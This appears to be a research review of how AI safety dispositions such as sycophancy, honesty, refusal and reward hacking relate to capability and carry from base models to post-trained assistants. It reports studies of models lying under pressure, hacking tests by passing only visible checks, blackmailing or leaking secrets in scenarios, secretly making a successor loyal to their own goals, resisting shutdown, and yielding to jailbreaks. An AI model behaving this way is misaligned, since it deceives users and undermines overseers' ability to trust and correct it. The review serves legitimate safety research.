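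A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also tested two kinds of automated jailbreak, and found correlations between capability and safety scores of −0.43 and −0.28 among chat models and −0.79 and −0.62 among base models. One plausible reason the link is stronger among base models is that the safety score counts every failed attack as safe, so a weak base model that can't write usable instructions for a crime gets a good score. Chat models can also refuse, and how often they do depends on how their developer trained them as well as on capability.

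How well capability predicts a safety score can depend on the metric as much as the topic. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common metric, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right on 90% of questions and always 90% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right on 50% and always 50% confident. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25 (lower is better), because the score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU correlates with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error alone correlates at only 0.20.

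### Knowing what is ethical and being inclined to do it

Ren and colleagues suggest a reason why ETHICS differs from MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy, two benchmarks whose scores correlate negatively with capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize that an action is wrong, which is a kind of knowledge. The other two measure propensities. MACHIAVELLI records what a model does when it can gain power or harm other characters in a game, and the sycophancy test records whether it goes along with the user. On this account, scores on benchmarks of ethical knowledge will probably rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of propensity may not.

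They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. In their own results, TruthfulQA scores follow capability as closely as ETHICS scores do, even though TruthfulQA's questions are meant to reveal a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, which sounds like a propensity. The MACHIAVELLI result is also weaker than it looks, because scores hardly differed between models, and a rank correlation can be large even when the differences in scores are tiny.

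Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They give a model a task with a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, then ask it neutral questions to see what it consistently answers about that fact without the pressure. If its statement in the task contradicts its neutral answers, they count the statement as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on the neutral questions and at −0.60 with honesty, which they define as the share of examples without a lie.

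Part of the negative correlation may come from this definition. When a model has no consistent answer to a question, it can't contradict itself, so the example counts as honest. Suppose a weak model answers 50% of the questions consistently, a strong one answers 90% consistently, and each contradicts itself on 40% of those. The weak model lies on 20% of all the examples and the strong one on 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, although they lie at the same rate on the questions they answer consistently.

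### Correlations within one set of models

*Safetywashing* reports almost the same correlation between capability and sycophancy for base models (−0.66) and chat models (−0.67). Each correlation compares models within one set, and neither compares a base model with its own post-trained version. We therefore can't conclude from them that a sycophantic base model becomes a sycophantic assistant.

We can work out how little the two numbers imply. Suppose post-training leaves the order of the models by capability unchanged. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of capability with base and chat sycophancy, the correlation between the two sycophancy scores must lie within

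r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With published correlations of −0.66 and −0.67, the correlation between the base score and the assistant's sycophancy could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1 (0.44 ± 0.56). The base score could therefore predict the assistant's sycophancy perfectly or not at all.

The assumption that chat models keep the capability order of their base models is optimistic. Qwen1.5 110B ranks second in capability score among the base models, but its chat version ranks seventh among the chat models.

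Some correlations change sign between the base models and the chat models, so a trend among base models may not hold among assistants. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, which don't give enough information to justify blaming either person, the more capable base models tended to be less biased, while the more capable chat models tended to be more biased. With so few models, the usual 95% intervals are about −0.08 to 0.62 for the base models and −0.66 to 0.02 for the chat models, so the true correlation could be close to zero in both. On CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, the sign changed in the opposite direction, from −0.32 among base models to 0.29 among chat models.

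### Holding capability fixed

Suppose researchers compare each base model with its post-trained version and find that the two safety scores correlate at 0.7, and that both correlate at 0.8 with capability. More capable models then do well on both safety tests, which alone could produce most of the 0.7 correlation. The base safety score may therefore add little to a prediction already based on capability.

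A partial correlation removes the part that capability explains. We predict each safety score from capability, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left. If b is the base safety score, p the post-trained safety score and c capability, the result is

(r_bp − r_bc × r_pc) / √((1 − r_bc²)(1 − r_pc²))

where r_bp is the correlation between b and p, and so on. The invented numbers give

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

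Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.64, so the base safety score adds very little: its partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.17. A raw correlation of 0.9 would have given a partial correlation of 0.72, which would be a strong result. If the 0.17 came from 26 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.53, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the base score helps at all.

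The adjustment depends on how accurately the benchmarks measure capability. Suppose the two safety scores each correlate with true capability at 0.8 and have no other link, so their raw correlation is 0.64. If the benchmark score correlates with true capability at 0.9, each safety score correlates with the benchmark score at 0.72, and the partial correlation is 0.25 instead of zero. A small positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that a base model's disposition persists through post-training.

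### What has changed since 2024

The main analysis in *Safetywashing* covers only open models, largely because evaluators can't get the answer probabilities that some tests need from closed models. The strongest models in the pool are Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and none of the models was trained to reason at length before answering. Ren, Basart and colleagues recommended repeating such an analysis whenever training methods change.

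*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a team of independent researchers, is the closest thing to a repeat. It combines MMLU and GPQA into a single measure of knowledge and correlates it with three outcomes: success on multi-step customer-service tasks, how often a model avoids blackmailing someone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well it resists jailbreaks. The study began with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and later added more, including models from 2026.

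| Outcome | Original models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.60 (20 models) | Not measured again |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Knowledge predicts task success but does not consistently predict either safety outcome. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.07. The changes between the two columns are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that newer models become safer as they become more capable. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per test and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

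They also calculated partial correlations with knowledge held fixed. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This suggests that one measure of a disposition can predict another beyond what knowledge explains. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and both scores come from the same post-trained model. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and controlling for knowledge of exam subjects may not fully correct for this. None of their other safety benchmarks had a clear partial correlation with either safety outcome.

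R-Judge, one of those benchmarks, tests recognition by asking a model to decide whether a recorded agent session was unsafe. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe sessions correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, much as ETHICS does with PC-1. The share of harmless sessions that a model correctly called harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 among the first nine models tested. Correlations from small pools of models can mislead. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between this share and AgentHarm safety (−0.64), which disappeared at 18 models (0.02).

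The developer seems to matter more than knowledge does for safety scores. Among the more capable models, the share of scenarios without blackmail or leaks ran from 1% to 100%. After adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation on this test and more than half on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues don't claim the developer is the cause, since each developer has only a few models in the pool. This is still what we would expect if safety scores depend heavily on the post-training recipe.

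Other recent comparisons point the same way:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between a model's rating on LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) and its tendency to choose harmful tools or actions. Claude 4 Sonnet had a much lower tendency than most models with higher ratings.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product lines with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The successor broke the rules less often in five lines and more often in four, with the largest increase, 22.8 percentage points, in Grok.
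- *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests and gave scores from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test can no longer rank the two models at the top, however different they may be in other situations.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards directly. It found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request for every system it tested, and that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025.

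### Sycophancy and reward hacking in newer models

The strong link between capability and sycophancy in *Safetywashing* doesn't clearly continue in later models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy against release date. Every model gave users more arguments for their own view than against it. Sycophancy rose slightly in models released since 2024, but the increase could be chance (p = 0.136). The comparison with *Safetywashing* is imperfect because release date is only a rough stand-in for capability, and one-sided advice is a different behavior from repeating a user's preferred answer.

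*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer under false pressure. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13%. But GPT-4.1 had little room to become more agreeable, because it already had a 92.5% bias towards accepting claims as true before any pressure. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a model can get a low sycophancy score because it was agreeable to begin with.

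Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that only passes the visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it as the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had some gap. But the gap also depends directly on capability, since a weaker agent may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the whole program. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less inclined to cheat.

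*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts exploits directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86% and 89% of the tasks, and both had an exploit rate of 0%. GPT-4o completed 80% and had a rate of 0.9%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%. An older, less capable model can evidently have a low rate too, so low capability alone does not explain the highest rates.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found that models generally hacked less as they solved more of its programming problems. The exceptions were o4-mini and GPT-5, which hacked more on problems with ambiguous instructions, though there were only nine such problems. The study also describes a limitation of any fixed set of tasks. A model that can solve a problem honestly has little reason to cheat on it, so a more capable model may hack less on the benchmark but still cheat on harder tasks. To test this, evaluators would have to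 give stronger models harder tasks, so that the difficulty is the same for each model.

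## Do a base model's dispositions predict those of the post-trained model?

The correlations in *Safetywashing* do not show whether a sycophantic base model becomes a sycophantic assistant. To find out, researchers have to measure the same model before and after post-training. Several groups have done this, mostly in 2026, but usually with few model families or only one post-training recipe.

A base model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so evaluators write a text in which an assistant is about to speak and check what the model predicts the assistant will do. The text may begin with "You are an artificial intelligence" or present a conversation between a user and an assistant. The wording can change the result a lot, so careful evaluators average over several versions.

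### Changing what the base model read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model learns from such text how an AI assistant behaves, and then behaves that way when acting as one.

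They compared four main variants, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents describe AI systems in difficult situations, choosing misaligned actions in one variant and aligned actions in the other.

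The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 as a check. They then gave all variants the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, closely following Olmo 3's recipe.

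The table shows how often each variant chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions. In the last column, the prompt also tells the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
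| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Post-training changed the order of the variants. The variant trained on synthetic documents about misaligned AI was the worst base model but became the second-best assistant, ahead of the two variants trained without synthetic documents. The other three variants stayed in order, but the gaps between them shrank. The gap between the variant trained on ordinary text and the one trained on synthetic documents about aligned AI fell from 36 points to 22, or to 24 with the extra prompt. Removing text about AI lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, but the post-trained model's by only 4 to 6. The results on the other 1,503 questions were similar.

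Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that was pretrained on many examples of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because variants trained on the misaligned documents only late in pretraining kept much of their misalignment. They chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time as base models, and 45% and 46% of the time after post-training.

Across all 11 variants, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.94 between the base models and the post-trained models with the extra prompt. On the fitted line, a 10-point difference between two base models shrinks to about 4.5 points after post-training. Most of the correlation comes from the large difference between variants with and without the aligned documents. Among the six variants with aligned documents, the base rates run from 1% to 9% and the post-trained rates from 7% to 14%,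 and the correlation is close to zero. A developer can therefore use the base score to identify a bad variant, but not to choose among good ones. Perplexity has a similar limit, since it separates large models from small ones but can fail to distinguish models of the same size.

Some dispositions persist even less through post-training. Tice and colleagues also gave the variants a personality test measuring Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The base models differed on these traits, but post-training removed most of the differences.

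Adding the aligned documents also reduced capability somewhat. Across seven benchmarks, the post-trained model without synthetic documents averaged 49%, and the three variants that added aligned documents to ordinary text averaged 45% to 47%. The largest drops were 11 points each, on ARC-Easy and PIQA, for the variant trained on the documents throughout pretraining. Each variant was trained only once, so some of this loss could be ordinary variation between runs.

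This is a controlled experiment, so it can show that the text caused the differences. But it covers one model size and one recipe, with no reinforcement learning, and uses only short questions with two options. We can't infer from it what would happen with another developer's recipe. On the same questions with the extra prompt, OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on none of the synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, about as rarely as the best variants. Llama 2 7B chose it 19% of the time. A law that holds across model families would have to predict such differences.

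### A gap that grows with each generation

A forecast can also fail because recipes change over time. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains the sessions of about 208,000 participants. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. Given the record of the session, the model assigns a probability to each possible response. The more probability it assigns to the person's actual response, the more human-like it is by this measure.

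This is a disposition only in a broad sense, and it is not closely related to safety. A post-trained model may do worse partly because it answers like an assistant rather than an ordinary person.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted human behavior better in almost every pair. The effect sizes (the average difference divided by the spread of the scores) were small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Differences in how certain the models were of their answers could not fully explain the gap.

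The Qwen models show why this is a problem for forecasts. The base models got better at predicting people with each generation, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Suppose a forecaster had the first two generations in this invented example and fitted a line to them.

| Generation | Base score | Post-trained score | Forecast |
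|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | used in the fit |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | used in the fit |
| 3 | 55 | 49 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 53 |

In the first two generations, the post-trained score rose by half a point for each extra point in the base score. The forecast therefore keeps rising with the base scores, but the post-trained scores stay flat because the recipes changed. The forecaster can refit the line after generation 3, but this corrects for the last recipe, not the next one. Binz and colleagues report the size of the gap but not whether the post-trained Qwen models improved, so real forecasts might be less wrong than this one.

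Post-training can make models more human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. Centaur predicted people better on new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28. Whether post-training makes a model more or less human-like depends on the purpose of the recipe, which can't be inferred from the base model's score.

### Early results on sycophancy

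Sycophancy is the behavior that researchers have compared for longest in models before and after post-training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of test questions, then compared how models of different sizes and with different amounts of preference training answered these questions. In the sycophancy questions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two views on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model takes the user's side.

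*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) ran these questions on Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, and on their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. Sycophancy rose with size in both groups, and instruction tuning raised it further. In preliminary tests, however, ChatGPT and Bard showed little sycophancy, possibly because their developers trained them on additional data or gave them special prompts.

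Later results don't support using these trends to forecast an assistant's sycophancy from its size plus a fixed amount for tuning. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) counted how many rounds of pressure a model withstands before it changes its position, and larger models held out longer. When users pushed unethical views, most base models held out longer than their instruction-tuned versions. For example, the Qwen2.5 72B base model lasted an average of 1.77 out of five rounds, compared with 1.32 for its tuned version. On questions with a false assumption, tuning had no clear effect.

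However, base models can look firm simply because they repeat themselves. In the study's debate scenario, they tended to produce the same text in every round, so the researchers left them out of that part of the measurement.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through post-training. SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B each have their own base model, while Tülu 3 8B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers used SycEval, the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT measures whether a model flatters people who ask for personal advice, for example by avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

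The table shows each base model's sycophancy score and the score of its final post-trained version, in percent.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Opinions | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

Post-training lowered the SycEval score of all three models and raised their scores on the other two tests. Whether post-training makes models more sycophantic therefore depends on the test, and forecasts have to be made for a specific test. On the opinion test, the base scores are nearly identical, so they can't help distinguish the assistants, whose scores are also nearly identical. On SycEval and ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 has the highest score both before and after post-training. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 swap places on SycEval and end up with almost the same score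 on ELEPHANT.

The base models' SycEval scores are hard to interpret. A base model may drop a correct answer because its answers are unstable and would change after any remark. Its score then partly measures this instability, which post-training reduces.

Most of the change in sycophancy came early in post-training, and after supervised fine-tuning the models scored on average about the same as the final versions. Preference training, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Testing a model right after supervised fine-tuning would therefore give a developer a better early estimate than testing the base model, though Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose by another 14 points between then and the end of post-training.

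### Thirty paths from base model to assistant

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 open training paths in 10 families, ranging from early pretraining to the released models. Some paths share a base model and then split.

In their test, the model reads a short first-person story, such as one about a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every model starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

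The neutral remark controls for verdict changes that come from a model's instability. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. If a model with that rate dropped its verdict 60% of the time after an opposing opinion, only the difference, 0.14, would count as yielding.

In most training paths, models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training, but the timing varied. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the developers added data with instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed at about 0.1 to 0.25 through pretraining and rose to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 paths, yielding typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the released model, increasing in some paths and decreasing in others.

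Since Olmo 3 7B's base model scores 0.54 and that of Apertus 8B scores 0.10, a change of 0.11 is small compared with some of the differences between base models. A forecast that simply repeats the base score might therefore beat a guess. Huang and Cai don't report such a forecast, but they do publish scores for some models on a second set of questions, about whether factual claims are true:

| Base model | Base score | Scores of the post-trained versions |
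|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.12 (Tülu 3), 0.22 (Meta), 0.25 (Hermes 3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.13 (Tülu 3), 0.09 (Meta), 0.16 (Hermes 3) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.35 | 0.29 (Instruct), 0.33 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.50 (Instruct), 0.68 (Think) |

The Olmo base models yield more than the Llama ones, and so do their assistants. But the larger Llama base model yields more than the smaller one, while Meta's and Hermes 3's assistants show the reverse. When Huang and Cai used each model's own chat format instead of plain text, the order also reversed for Tülu 3. The three assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B range from 0.12 to 0.25 depending on the post-training recipe, and the base score alone cannot predict these differences.

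### Which questions make the model give in

Two models with the same average score may yield to pressure on different stories. Huang and Cai measured how much each model yields on each of 240 stories, then predicted a released model's results from an earlier checkpoint, story by story. They first took out whatever they could predict from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. Their measure is the share of the remaining error that the checkpoint's pattern of yielding removes, where 0 means the pattern adds nothing and 1 means a perfect prediction.

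The base model was almost useless for predicting the post-trained model's dispositions. Across the 29 paths, its median score was 0.03 and its highest was 0.31. Checkpoints taken after preference training scored 0.78 to 0.97 on the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 paths that included it, but in OLMo 2 32B most of the final pattern formed later, during reinforcement learning. Other assistants built on the same base model were also poor predictors. For Tülu 3 8B, its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best of the other assistants removed only 19%.

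Two models post-trained from the same base model can respond very differently to an opposing opinion. On the peanut story, the chance that Hermes 3 8B drops its verdict rises from 12% to 94% when it is given an opposing opinion. For Meta's assistant, the chance rises only from 49% to 60%.

This limits how useful a base-model forecast is to a safety team. Even if it gets the average right, it won't show which situations to examine. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to list the fifth of stories on which Tülu 3 70B yields most. The list from the model's own checkpoint after preference training was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% for random picks.

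The exception in Huang and Cai was a group of five versions of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. For these, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94. A base model seems to predict the post-trained model's pattern better when post-training is lighter, but these versions are research models and not typical assistants.

The method has some limits. The main measure compares the probabilities of two verdict words, and some models' written answers agree with it only loosely. The stories are all in English and each has two possible verdicts. Open-ended advice might give different results.

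Sycophancy also appears in base models from other developers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 7B base model gave in to misleading cues about as often as instruction-tuned models do, which the researchers treated as an exception. A rule such as "base models rarely give in" would therefore have failed for one of the five families.

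### Refusal

A base model rarely refuses anything, because developers teach refusal in post-training. The base model may still affect how well that training works. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, produced by three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixtures. They safety-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples.

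The data mixture accounted for 49% of the differences in how often the resulting models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for another 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for the rest. The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the mixture), but something in the base model evidently carries over when the post-training recipe is fixed. Chang and colleagues report how the models refuse after safety training, but they don't report a base-model score that would forecast it.

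Which jailbreaks work on a model depends mostly on its pretraining run. Two models post-trained from the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.98). For two base models trained on the same data mixture in different runs, the correlation was 0.81, barely higher than for models trained on different mixtures (0.78). A developer who repeats a pretraining run can't assume that the same jailbreaks will work on the new model.

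Outside such experiments, the post-training recipe is usually unknown. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and that refusal varied substantially between developers' released models. The developers' safety data are not public, so we can't separate the effects of the base model from those of the recipe.

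### No scaling law for dispositions yet

The table shows how many models, families and recipes the main comparisons cover.

| Study | Base models | Families | Post-training recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 11 variants of one size | 1 | 1 |
| Binz and colleagues | Several sizes | 3, plus older Qwen models | Each developer's own, for three purposes |
| *Simple synthetic data* | PaLM, up to 540B | 1 | 1 |
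| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 3, one per base model |
| Huang and Cai | 30 training paths, some with a shared base | 10 | Each developer's own |
| *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* | 5 | 5 | 5, one per base model |
| Chang and colleagues | 75, without base scores | 1 | 1, plus a check with other safety data |

No published study appears to have fitted a curve from base models' dispositions to those of their post-trained versions across many families and then tested it on held-out families. Huang and Cai come closest in coverage, but they use their data to predict which questions a model yields on. They list seven earlier studies that follow sycophancy or related traits through training, the widest of which covers six families. Even paired comparisons across many families seem to be missing for social bias and models' stated values.

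*From Data to Behavior* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting how fine-tuning will change one model, Qwen3 14B, by examining the training data beforehand. In one test, fine-tuning on harmless instruction data raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method had predicted 52.10%. The method got the direction right, but assuming no change would have been closer.

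The scores that Yang and colleagues published are enough for a toy version of the missing test. We forecast each model's final score by adding the average change in the other two models to its base score. For example, ELEPHANT scores rose by 33.3 points for SmolLM3 and 33.9 for Olmo 3, so the forecast for Tülu 3 is 47.5 + 33.6 = 81.1. The real score is 74.0. As a baseline, we ignore the base scores and forecast the average final score of the other two models.

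| Test | Average error with base scores | Average error without |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 7.6 points | 15.8 points |
| Opinions | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| ELEPHANT | 4.7 points | 8.4 points |

The base scores halve the error on SycEval and nearly halve it on ELEPHANT. This hints that base dispositions contain some information about the assistant, but the evidence covers only three families. Much of the gain comes from Olmo 3 alone, which scores high on both tests before and after post-training.

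Huang and Cai's checkpoints would allow the same calculation with ten families. Models in one family aren't independent, so the checkpoints would count as roughly ten observations. If base and post-trained yielding correlated at 0.7 across the ten families, the 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92.

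## What would have to hold for these methods to work on dispositions?

The toy forecast based on Yang and colleagues' sycophancy scores assumed only that post-training shifts every model by about the same amount. A real scaling law for dispositions would need more assumptions. Ruan and colleagues assume in their equations that scores depend on a few common factors, which change steadily with compute. They left instruction-tuned models out of their main pool to avoid complications, so they didn't have to assume anything about post-training. To forecast an assistant's dispositions from its base model, we would also have to assume that both models can take the same test, that post-training draws out tendencies from pretraining instead of replacing them, and that the post-training recipe matters less than the base model.

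### Common factors

If dispositions vary together as capability scores do, a few measurements of a base model could stand in for many.

Among assistants, alignment-related behaviors largely vary together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 such behaviors. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and no other component stood out from random data. The one exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative weight (−0.11) on the first component, so a forecast from that component would miss a tendency that safety teams particularly want to know about.

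But this component may come from post-training. A developer that takes safety seriously will probably work on reducing flattery, deception and harmful advice together, so its models would do well on all three even if the tendencies were unrelated. Tests of the base models could not reveal a pattern that developers added later.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) provides better evidence because it includes a base model. The researchers used prompts and training to push three models towards various traits, which gave 73 to 89 versions of each model, and applied factor analysis to the results. They found the same three factors in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The similarity score was at least 0.92 in every model, where 1 means identical factors and random data rarely scored above 0.58. However, these factors describe which traits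 change together when prompts or training push a single model. Models from different developers may differ from one another in other ways.

Factor models can fit poorly even for capabilities, as Kearns points out. A forecast can do without common factors by predicting each disposition from its own base-model score, but developers would then have to run a separate base-model test for every disposition they care about.

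### Steady change with scale

Capabilities rise with compute partly because every developer wants them to, but developers don't share a goal for many dispositions. A model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too, so each developer has to choose a balance and may choose a different one for its next model.

Sycophancy rose with size in Google's PaLM models but fell with size in Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants. Pretraining data also matters, as the late jump in Olmo 3 7B's yielding shows.

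Even a steady trend could be hard to see. Chang and colleagues found that a single safety-trained model's rate of failing to refuse typically differs by 3.4 percentage points from the average for all models with the same pretraining data. If the true rate fell by two points between a 1B and a 7B model, researchers would have to train several models of each size to detect the drop.

A logistic curve can also have the wrong shape, because it only rises or only falls. In the gambling example of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, it could forecast how often a model takes a gamble but not how much the model wins, since winnings peak at a moderate level of caution.

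This assumption is the least important of the five, since it matters only for predicting a model that nobody has pretrained yet.

### The same test for both models

Evaluators can often give the base model and the post-trained model nearly the same prompt. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", at many points in post-training. For the base models, they added only the word "Response:" after the question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

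The same prompt may measure different things in a base model and an assistant. A base model's answer depends on whether the question looks like part of a forum thread, a survey or an interview. Its score partly reflects the range of people who might have written the reply, while an assistant's score reflects the one character its developer trained.

Questionnaires about a model's own tendencies are easy to give to a base model but may not measure behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their responses to 20 ordinary requests and found that the two diverged.

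These methods need base models to score differently, and on some tests they barely do. If every base model refuses between 0% and 2% of harmful requests, the refusal scores can't predict which assistants will refuse most.

A test also has to give consistent results. Its reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models rather than noise. Chang and colleagues estimated it by collecting 20 responses to each prompt, scoring the odd- and even-numbered responses separately, and correlating the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the whole test is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.6. For a base model, it would be better to put different prompt wordings in each half.

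A reliable judge can still make a consistent error. Chang and colleagues' automated judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 28%. If a judge makes more mistakes on a base model's rambling answers than on an assistant's, the two scores are not directly comparable. A fitted curve can correct for this if the error is the same for every model family, but not if it varies between families.

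Post-trained scores are noisy as well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models. The random seed, the fine-tuning data and the sampling temperature all changed the harmfulness scores, often substantially.

### Does post-training draw out tendencies or replace them?

The best evidence that tendencies survive fine-tuning comes from an experiment that swapped instruction datasets between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its usual instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality".

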